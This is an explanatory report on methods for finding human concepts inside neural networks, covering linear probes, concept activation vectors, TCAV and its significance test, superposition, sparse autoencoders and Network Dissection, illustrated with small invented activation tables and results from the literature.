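# Probing neural networks for human concepts: saliency, selectivity and the tools for analysing them

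## What does it mean for a neural network to encode a concept?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input (a photograph, a sentence, a patient's record) into an output (a label, the next word, an estimate of risk) through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps depend on numbers, often billions of them, which a training procedure rather than a person adjusts until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Engineers therefore choose how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks.

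Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network has learned. One long-standing approach is to take concepts people already have, such as "car", "past tense" or "heart failure", and look for them in the numbers the network computes while producing an output. This approach began in the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that parts of a network can learn to represent properties people recognise. It flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers trained small classifiers, known as probes, to recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from the numbers computed inside language models.

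### Layers, neurons and activations

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. Each position in the new list is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. "Activation" can also refer to the whole list of values.

A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a fixed offset, and replaces a negative result with zero. For example, a neuron might have weights 1 and −0.5 and an offset of −0.5. If the incoming numbers are 3 and 1, its activation is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. If they are 1 and 4, the sum is 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the activation is 0.

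Now suppose that a layer has just two neurons and that someone runs four photographs through it. The numbers here are invented:

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Striped? | Zebra? | Shows a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rider on a brown horse | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man in a striped shirt | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra on its own | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

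The two neuron columns come from the network, and the three columns on the right come from a person who looked at the pictures. In most research in this area, a concept is just such a column of ones and zeros.

### What counts as a concept

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) scores neurons this way, using one table of activations (samples by neurons) and one of labels (samples by concepts). Its labels are diagnosis codes from hospital records, from broad ones such as "signs and symptoms" down to "cardiogenic shock". *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences generated from a grammar that fixed the labels in advance: active or passive voice, past or present tense, sentiment, and subject domain. Sentiment had three values, so much of the analysis splits it into three yes-or-no concepts.

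Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as any distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, even if no human language has a name for it. A network may well rely on such unnamed concepts, and a method that starts from labels will miss them. Labels also cannot separate two concepts that hold for exactly the same inputs, because both have the same column of labels.

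### One neuron, a direction, or neither

"Striped" is the easy case in the table because a single neuron encodes it. Neuron 1 has the value 2 on both striped pictures and 0 on the others. Real networks contain similar neurons. Some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves, and researchers who inspected older language models by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Neuroscientists have long debated a similar idea, the "grandmother cell".

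"Zebra" is harder because neuron 1 has the same value for the zebra and the striped shirt, and neuron 2 has the same value for the zebra and the horse. But the sum of the two is 4 for the zebra and at most 2 for everything else, so a cut-off at 3 separates the zebra from the rest. A weighted sum of activations measures position along a direction in a space with one axis per neuron. A linear probe learns such weights from labelled examples, and the resulting direction is called a concept activation vector (CAV).

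The best-known directions come from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model: take "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises from cases like this. It holds that a layer's activations are approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present:

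activations ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where aᵢ is the direction for concept i and zᵢ its strength on the current input.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that even if directions are what matter, there can be a reason to look at single neurons, depending on the architecture. Where a layer applies its zeroing step to each neuron separately, the neuron axes are special, and training somewhat encourages concepts to line up with them. Elsewhere the axes are arbitrary. One could rotate them and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and the network would behave identically with completely different "neurons". Elhage and colleagues use "neuron" only for the special axes. This report follows Knauer and colleagues in using it for any coordinate of a layer's output, though some coordinates may be no more meaningful than any other direction.

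The direction in which a network stores a concept can also differ from the direction in which one should read it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the two in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). Reading "cat" along (1, 0) fails because a happy text without a cat also scores 1. Reading it along (1, −1) works because a cat adds 1 and happiness adds 0. A probe can therefore be perfectly accurate even if its weights point in a different direction from the one in which the network stores the concept.

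No direction separates the images that show a person from those that don't. The activations for the rider and the shirt add up to (2, 2), and so do those for the sofa and the zebra. Any weighted sum therefore gives both pairs the same total, so it cannot put both members of one pair above a threshold and both members of the other below it. The activations do contain the information, since a person appears exactly when one neuron is active and the other is not, but only a non-linear rule can extract it.

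It is unclear how often this happens in real networks. Barez and colleagues list many counterexamples to the linear hypothesis but treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes five families of factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. At a middle layer, a non-linear probe scored above 0.7 on all five, while a linear readout scored 0. The paper calls such concepts non-linearly encoded. However, its linear measure seems to test whether a concept lines up with the directions that the model turns into output words, so another direction might still encode the concept linearly.

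### More concepts than neurons

A layer with two neurons can represent two concepts with one neuron each, but a third concept has to use neurons already assigned to the others. Ordinary text involves far more distinguishable properties than any layer has neurons, so if a network represents most of them, it cannot have a separate neuron for each. The alternative has long been called distributed representation, in which each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

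Superposition is the more specific claim that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This is possible if the concepts' directions are *almost* at right angles to one another. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions exactly at right angles, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with d. Because the angles are not exact, a measurement along one direction picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

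Elhage and colleagues showed this trade-off in a tiny network, which they trained to compress five input properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

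Properties arranged in a pentagon interfere with one another. The reading along one corner's direction is 1 when that corner's property is present, 0.31 when a neighbour's is, and −0.81 when one of the two far corners' is. The zeroing step removes the negative readings, but the 0.31 remains as noise unless an offset cancels it. This is tolerable as long as the properties rarely occur together. If each of the five occurs independently in 10% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each occurs in half of them.

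The pentagon also shows why single neurons become hard to interpret. If one corner lies along the axis of neuron 1, that neuron takes the values 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81 on the five properties, so it responds to all of them. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Crowding also complicates interventions. Three concepts at right angles in three dimensions cannot all stay at right angles in two, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates, so a push along one of them moves at least one other.

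Garg and colleagues worked out how many neurons a layer needs to store m concepts when at most k of them are active on any input. On the order of k² log m neurons are enough for a linear probe to read each concept with small error. Because m appears only inside the logarithm, doubling the number of neurons roughly squares the number of concepts that fit. They also proved that linear probes need nearly this many neurons, whereas non-linear probes need only about k log(m/k). The number of neurons required therefore depends mostly on how many concepts are active at once.

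That result shows what is possible, but whether large networks really work this way remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can have another cause. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that a network's random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than concepts to represent.

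The most popular response to superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained on the activations of the network under study. An encoder turns the activations into a list several times as long, and a decoder approximately reconstructs the activations from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the list's entries, so that only a few are active on any input. Each entry is a candidate feature with its own direction. Training uses no concept labels, so people or automated pipelines try to name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Probing instead starts with a chosen concept and looks for it in the activations.

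For a concept that one can already label, a probe is usually a better tool than an SAE. Mueller and colleagues found that probes matched their known concepts considerably better than SAE features did, and that it typically took about ten SAE features to capture a concept. SAEs are useful for finding things that nobody thought to label. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in the layers with a per-neuron activation function describe a language model's workings as sparsely as SAE features do, so individual neurons are still worth scoring, at least in those layers.

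### Four questions and two overworked words

Someone who claims that a network "encodes heart failure" may be answering any of these questions:

1. Can one read the concept from the activations?
2. How strongly does a particular neuron or feature respond to it?
3. How specifically does it respond to that concept rather than to others?
4. Does the network use the information when it produces its output?

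The answers to these questions can easily differ. In the invented table, one can read "zebra" perfectly from the two neurons together, but not from either one alone. A neuron may respond strongly to heart failure and just as strongly to three other diagnoses. Another may have a barely detectable association with one concept and none with the rest, which makes it perfectly specific but practically useless. In the Gemma experiment, pushing the activations towards a fact that a probe could read had no effect on the output. This does not prove that the model doesn't use the fact, since the experiment pushed in only one direction per concept. Labels and activations are enough to answer the first three questions, but the last requires intervening on the running network.

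Knauer and colleagues use "saliency" to mean the strength of the statistical association between a neuron's activations and a concept's labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The word most often brings to mind saliency maps, which are heat maps over an image that show how sensitive a prediction is to each pixel. From here on, "saliency" has the first meaning, and the heat maps are called "saliency maps".

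"Selectivity" has three meanings, so it will always carry a qualifier:

- *Neuron selectivity*, from Knauer and colleagues, is the share of a neuron's total saliency that belongs to one concept. A neuron with saliencies of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for three concepts has a selectivity of 0.6 for the one it favours.
- *Probe selectivity* comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, and describes the probe, not the neuron. It is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on a control task with random ones. Their linear probe for parts of speech got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points.
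- *Steering selectivity* concerns interventions. Mueller and colleagues amplify one feature and divide the change in its target concept by the summed changes in the other concepts. The result can exceed 1, which a share never does.

Knauer and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for the word "selectivity" and the original saliency-map paper for "saliency", but define both terms differently, so their numbers are not comparable with those in the cited papers.

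## How does one test whether a layer encodes a concept?

The standard test is to train a probe on a layer's activations and check how well it predicts the concept's labels for new inputs. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes of this kind in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. A probe has its own adjustable weights, but using it does not change the network.

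Their probes predicted the categories that the network had learned to recognise. At each layer, a probe multiplied the activations by a table of weights, added offsets and converted the scores into probabilities. In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, the probe's error rate was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step in between.

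This happens because the information becomes easier to extract, even though no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the bytes in the image file. Both contain the lion, but a person can quickly recognise it only in the photograph. So a poor probe score doesn't prove that the information is missing, as "shows a person" in the invented table above illustrates.

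A good score also doesn't prove that training put the information in the layer. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network with random weights cut the probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's address a related worry, that the probe itself has learned the task.

### From examples to a concept activation vector

A probe can just as well predict labels that the network never saw. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept by supplying examples of it, and introduced the term "concept activation vector" for the direction that results. For "striped", the procedure is as follows:

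1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of other photographs, usually random ones.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer. If the layer's output is a grid, string its values together into one long list.
3. Fit a linear classifier: find weights w and an offset b that make w·a + b positive for the activations a of striped photographs and negative for the others.
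4. Measure how well the classifier does on photographs left out of step 3. Kim and colleagues used a test set a third the size of the training set.
5. Rescale w to length 1. This is the CAV.

The classifier's boundary consists of the points where w·a + b = 0. Moving along the boundary doesn't change that sum, so any such move is at right angles to w. The CAV, w, is therefore perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the striped side. A step in that direction raises the classifier's score more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

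Step 4 can also show which layers encode a concept. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours were accurate at every layer, while probes for objects and people became more accurate in the higher layers. For one experiment, 30 pictures per concept, collected from a search engine, were enough.

The choice of negative examples matters at least as much as the number of positive ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for "is a politician". If the negatives are names of people who aren't politicians, a direction for politics in general will separate the two groups. If the negatives are random words, a direction for people will separate them. The probe's accuracy will look excellent in both cases, even though neither dataset isolates the concept.

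A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate list of activations for each, so one must also choose which tokens' activations to use. To probe for the language of a passage, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole passage. After averaging, however, one can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns.

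Finally, plain accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts. If 1% of inputs have the concept, a probe that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. Two other measures are common:

- *F1* combines precision P (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall R (the share of true positives that it finds) as 2PR/(P + R).
- *AUC* is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance.

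### Classifier weights or the difference of means

Step 3 leaves open which linear classifier to fit. Logistic regression turns w·a + b into a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. A support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest gap on either side, so the examples closest to the boundary determine the result. A simpler option is to skip the classifier altogether, average the activations of each group and subtract:

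v = mean(with the concept) − mean(without it)

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call the difference-of-means direction a Pattern-CAV. Researchers who study language models call it a "mass-mean probe". *Navigating Neural Space* derives it by predicting each neuron's activation from the label, the reverse of what a classifier does. For yes-or-no labels, the best prediction gives exactly this direction.

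The two approaches can disagree even on perfectly clean data. Recall the network that stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), and take six texts of varying happiness:

| Happiness | Without a cat | With a cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 4 | (4, 4) | (5, 4) |

The means are (2, 2) for the texts without a cat and (3, 2) for those with one, so the difference of means is (1, 0), the direction in which the network stores "cat". But this direction is bad at detecting cats. The texts without a cat score 0, 2 and 4 along it and those with a cat score 1, 3 and 5, so no cut-off classifies more than four of the six correctly. A support vector machine finds a direction proportional to (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the stored direction, along which every text with a cat scores 1 and every text without one scores 0.

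Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. The classifier's weights combine the concept's own direction with whatever is needed to cancel other sources of variation, which Pahde and colleagues call distractors. The weights also depend on the scale of each neuron's values. If neuron 1's values were all a thousand times larger, the classifier would need a weight a thousand times smaller for it, and its direction would become (0.001, −1), which is almost entirely neuron 2. The difference of means would still lie along neuron 1. Rescaling all the neurons to a common range before training reduces this problem, but people often omit that step. The strength of the penalty on large weights also affects the classifier's direction, as does the random seed, especially when there are few examples.

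The difference of means also has a weakness, because any imbalance in the examples shifts it. Adding three more cat texts with happiness 4 moves the mean of the cat texts to (4, 3). The difference is then (2, 1), which represents partly cat and partly happiness, while the support vector machine's direction does not change.

To find out how much this matters in real networks, Pahde and colleagues created concepts whose true direction they could calculate. They inserted timestamps into some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated synthetic birds whose class depended on one body part. They took the true direction to be the difference between the activations for the same image with and without the concept. At all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's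 weights were, but the weights separated the examples better. The comparison slightly favours the difference of means, since the "true" direction is itself a difference of activations. Even so, the pattern matches the toy example, and Pahde and colleagues sensibly recommend using a classifier to detect whether a concept is present and the difference of means when the direction itself matters.

### Probes limited to a few neurons

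A probe on a whole layer can succeed without revealing which neurons contribute, and examining neurons one at a time misses concepts that several of them encode together. As a compromise, Gurnee and colleagues use sparse probing, in which the probe can have non-zero weights on at most k neurons, and they vary k. For "zebra" in the earlier table, a probe with k = 1 classifies three of the four photographs correctly, and one with k = 2 classifies all four correctly.

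Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 4,096 neurons contains more than 11 billion sets of three. One shortcut is to rank the neurons individually, for instance by the difference between their average activations with and without the concept, and keep the top k. Another is to start with many neurons and repeatedly retrain the probe, each time discarding those with the smallest weights. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also used an optimisation algorithm that provably finds the best set, but only among the neurons kept by an initial ranking. In every case they then fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the chosen neurons.

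Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties of text in seven language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers they found many neurons that seemed to detect a particular compound word almost perfectly, but in a wider sample of text the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three such neurons were each unreliable at detecting "social security", but the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else observed. The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model.

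In the middle layers, by contrast, single neurons responded to broad contexts such as French text, US patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One neuron was active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property. The drop was clearest for programming languages and facts about people, while the number needed for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some properties may spread over more neurons as models grow. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

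If one neuron predicts a concept poorly but three together predict it well, the network may store the concept in superposition, or the concept may be a combination of others. "Zebra" in the invented table is a combination, since neuron 1 responds to stripes and neuron 2 to a horse-like shape. Rare properties are also easy to overlook. One neuron identified the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of the text on which it was active. The rest was section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negatives to affect the score.

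### Sparse probes on SAE features

If neurons respond to mixtures of concepts, probing SAE features instead might work better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. They trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

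For each task, the researchers chose the best method on separate validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on the test data. Choosing by test performance would have favoured the larger set of candidates. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or classes were imbalanced. With wrong labels, validation data would be unreliable, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found no advantage for the SAE probe.

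The SAE probes often did worse on new kinds of input, although the researchers had hoped that interpretable features would generalise better. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was broader than what it detected.

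Earlier work reported an advantage for SAE probes, and the choice of baseline explains at least part of the difference in results. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes that pooled each feature by taking its maximum over all tokens. These beat ordinary probes on about 20% of tasks when the ordinary probes read only the last token, but on about 9% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the conflicting studies also used different features and classifiers, so pooling may not explain all of the disagreement.

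*SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares probes and SAEs on synthetic activations built from known features. This avoids a problem with tests on real language models, where nobody knows which concepts the model uses, so a probe might outperform an SAE by exploiting something else. Logistic regression recovered the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) casts doubt on SAEs' successes as well. SAEs with core parts left at random values did about as well at single-feature probing as fully trained ones, because among tens of thousands of features some will match a concept by chance.

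Newer designs have made little difference so far. The SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat earlier ones on a standard SAE benchmark but were only marginally better on the 113 tasks.

### TCAV: from the layer to the output

The probe describes only the layer, whereas Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how the network's output would change if the layer's activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. Kim and colleagues developed CAVs for this method.

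Let a be the activations at the chosen layer for an input x, let h(a) be the score that the remaining layers compute from them for a class such as "zebra", and let v be the CAV. A step of size ε along v changes neuron i by εvᵢ. If ε is small, this changes the output by about εvᵢ times the slope of h with respect to that neuron. Adding up these changes over all neurons and dividing by ε gives the sensitivity of the output to the concept, known in calculus as a directional derivative:

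S(x) = lim [h(a + εv) − h(a)]/ε = ∇h(a) · v, as ε → 0

Here ∇h(a) is the list of slopes. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (number of inputs x in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, that the CAV for "striped" is (1, 0), and that the rest of the network computes the zebra score as a₁ + a₂ − 3·max(0, a₁ − a₂). For four invented photographs of zebras, a step of 0.1 along the CAV has these effects:

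| Photograph | Activations | Zebra score | After the step | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 3 | 3.1 | 1 |
| B | (2, 3) | 5 | 5.1 | 1 |
| C | (2, 4) | 6 | 6.1 | 1 |
| D | (3, 2) | 2 | 1.8 | −2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Counting only the signs of the sensitivities makes TCAV scores easy to compare across classes and layers, but it discards the sizes. If the 3 in the formula were a 6, photograph D's sensitivity would be −5 and the average sensitivity would fall from 0.25 to −0.5. A small step towards "striped" would then lower the zebra score on average, yet the TCAV score would still be 0.75. A concept that raises the output by a tiny amount for every zebra gets the maximum score of 1. Ranking concepts by TCAV score can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the size of their effect. Kim and colleagues mention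 that one could use the magnitudes instead.

Near the output, the remaining layers may be linear. The slopes are then the same for every input, so a single CAV can only produce a score of 0 or 1.

The score also depends on which direction is used to represent the concept. In the cat example, suppose the output rises by 1 for each unit of neuron 1 and by 2 for each unit of neuron 2. The sensitivity is then 1 along the difference of means, (1, 0), and 1 − 2 = −1 along the classifier's direction, (1, −1). (Rescaling the CAV to length 1 doesn't affect the sign.) The same network and texts therefore give a TCAV score of 1 with the first CAV and 0 with the second.

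Pahde and colleagues used synthetic birds to check which kind of CAV gives better scores. Only one body part identified each class, so a network that recognised the birds had to depend on that part, and the score should have been far from 0.5. CAVs from the difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, while CAVs from classifiers did so in only one.

### The significance test

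Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless ones, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time with a different batch of random negatives. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores, with 0.5 as the null hypothesis, because a random direction is as likely to raise the output as to lower it. The test statistic is

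t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)

The procedure also halves the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. In GoogLeNet, it removed a high score for the concept "dotted" in the class "zebra" at one layer.

With 500 runs, the test is sensitive to very small effects. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.52 is hardly interesting, yet it gives a t of about 4.5, which is highly significant. Each run uses new negatives but the same concept examples, so if every "striped" photograph also shows grass, the grass influences all 500 CAVs and the test won't detect it.

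### What the original experiments found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to the widely used image classifiers GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many of the scores came from relative CAVs, which use examples of rival concepts as negatives, such as dotted and meshed textures for "striped". As expected, "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dog sleds. Other results revealed biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race, though neither network had labels for gender or race.

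The plausibility of these results is only weak evidence, so they also built a test where the right answer was approximately known. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each image. In one version the caption always named the object. In the others, a random word replaced the correct one in some proportion of the images. They trained four networks on data with different proportions of random words, and each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both.

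The networks were then tested on images without captions to see whether they had relied on the picture or the caption. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, even where the caption was always correct. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when the captions were less reliable. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed this pattern.

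Kim and colleagues then showed 50 people saliency maps for the same networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were. People answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is good evidence that TCAV can reveal something that saliency maps do not. But a caption and a photographed object are much easier to separate than most pairs of concepts, and the experiment covered only a few classes.

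TCAV was last applied to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use in diagnosis had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 scored fairly high. The network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, so TCAV had identified a plausible cause of the error. The consulting doctor wanted to make the network give that sign less weight.

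### How stable are CAVs and TCAV scores?

The negatives are usually a random sample, so two analysts with the same network and concept images will get different CAVs. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) describes how one run might give a TCAV score of 0.7, which would mean the concept has a positive influence, while another might give 0.5, which would mean it has none.

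Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild assumptions, a CAV from logistic regression settles on a fixed direction as the number N of random examples grows, and that its variance shrinks as 1/N. Support vector machines and the difference of means behave the same way. Experiments on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text confirmed the rate. In their comparison on tabular data, the difference of means was the most stable method for a given amount of computing time, and they cite an average speed-up of about 46 times over training a classifier. *FastCAV* (2025) also offers a substitute for the support vector machine that needs less computation, and reports similar insights when TCAV uses it.

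In most of the experiments, however, the variance of TCAV scores stayed roughly constant as N grew, even though the CAVs became more precise. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to the fact that the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Some inputs have a sensitivity very close to zero, and for these a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign. Suppose that 60% of a class's inputs have clearly positive sensitivities, 20% have clearly negative ones, and the remaining 20% are close to zero and flip together. The score will then jump between 0.6 and 0.8 however many random examples one collects.

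Averaging over several runs helps because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. In this example, 25 runs would reduce the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.02. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend putting all the random examples into one large run to get a stable direction, but dividing them among several smaller runs and averaging the results to get a stable TCAV score.

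The second recommendation, however, pulls the average score towards 0.5, because smaller runs give noisier CAVs. Suppose an input's true sensitivity is 1, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 when one run uses all the examples. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate is positive about 98% of the time. If the examples are divided among 16 runs, each run's estimate has a standard deviation of 2 and is positive only about 69% of the time. The average over many such runs will be stable, but lower than the score that the limiting CAV would give. *α-TCAV* (2026) describes this trade-off as a choice between overconfident scores from a single precise CAV and underconfident ones from averaging.

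Repeated runs also don't account for the choice of negative pool, since they all draw from the same one. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that this choice is fairly arbitrary and can strongly affect the CAV, and they use this in an attack that manipulates the CAV. *GCAV* (2025) reports an attack on the positive examples, which altered the images for "dotted" so that their activations at one layer of GoogLeNet moved closer to those for "striped". The TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, although the network had not changed.

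## How strongly does a single neuron respond to a concept?

A probe limited to one neuron still has a weight and an offset to train. Measuring directly how closely a neuron's activations follow a concept's labels requires no training, and it takes so little compute that it can be done for every pair of neuron and concept.

### Overlap with labelled image regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored image classifiers this way. It studied convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in the image. Each unit in these layers produces an activation map, a grid of activations that shows where in the image the unit responds. To find out what the units respond to, the researchers merged several existing datasets into one called Broden, whose labels cover 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact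 pixels where the concept appears, but texture and scene labels apply to a whole image.

For each unit and each concept, the method works as follows:

1. Run the images through the network and collect the unit's activations at all positions.
2. Find the cut-off that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where it reaches the cut-off.
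4. Count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both.

The result is the intersection over union (IoU). It is 1 if the marked and labelled regions match exactly and 0 if they never overlap. If a unit marks 500 pixels, dogs cover 1,000, and 200 pixels are in both regions, the IoU is 200/(500 + 1,000 − 200) ≈ 0.15.

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeded 0.04. When a unit passed this threshold for several concepts, they kept the one with the highest IoU. They summarised a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects.

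An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low but still far above chance. If the marked and labelled regions are the same size, an overlap of 8% is enough to pass. A unit that marks a random 0.5% of the pixels has an expected IoU of at most about 0.005 for any concept. Because each unit marks a fixed 0.5% of the pixels, it can't score above 0.025 on a concept that covers 20% of the image area, even if every marked pixel lies inside the concept. The method can therefore miss units that respond to very common concepts. It can also miss units that respond to very rare ones, because the marked area is then much larger than the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other IoU cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

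Human raters also checked the labels by looking at 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judging whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few concepts for the simple patterns found there. These percentages cover only units that people had already found interpretable (194 of 256 in the last layer and 57 of 96 in the first).

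Among the architectures tested, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because detecting the objects in a scene helps to recognise it. The training task also affected which concepts had detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input.

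Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. A layer with few detectors may still have learned a lot, because a unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden scores badly even if it responds cleanly.

### What happens when the axes are rotated

Scoring single units makes sense only if they are more interpretable than random combinations of units. Earlier research had suggested that the two were equally interpretable.

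The invented table of four photographs shows what is at stake. Rotating its two axes by 45 degrees replaces the neurons with two new units, (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and (n₂ − n₁)/√2:

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rider on a brown horse | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Man in a striped shirt | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Zebra on its own | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 0 |

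Before the rotation, neuron 1 detected stripes. After it, no cut-off on either new unit separates the striped pictures from the rest, but new unit 1 detects the zebra, which used to take two neurons. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, a rotation in a real network should also add about as many detectors as it removes.

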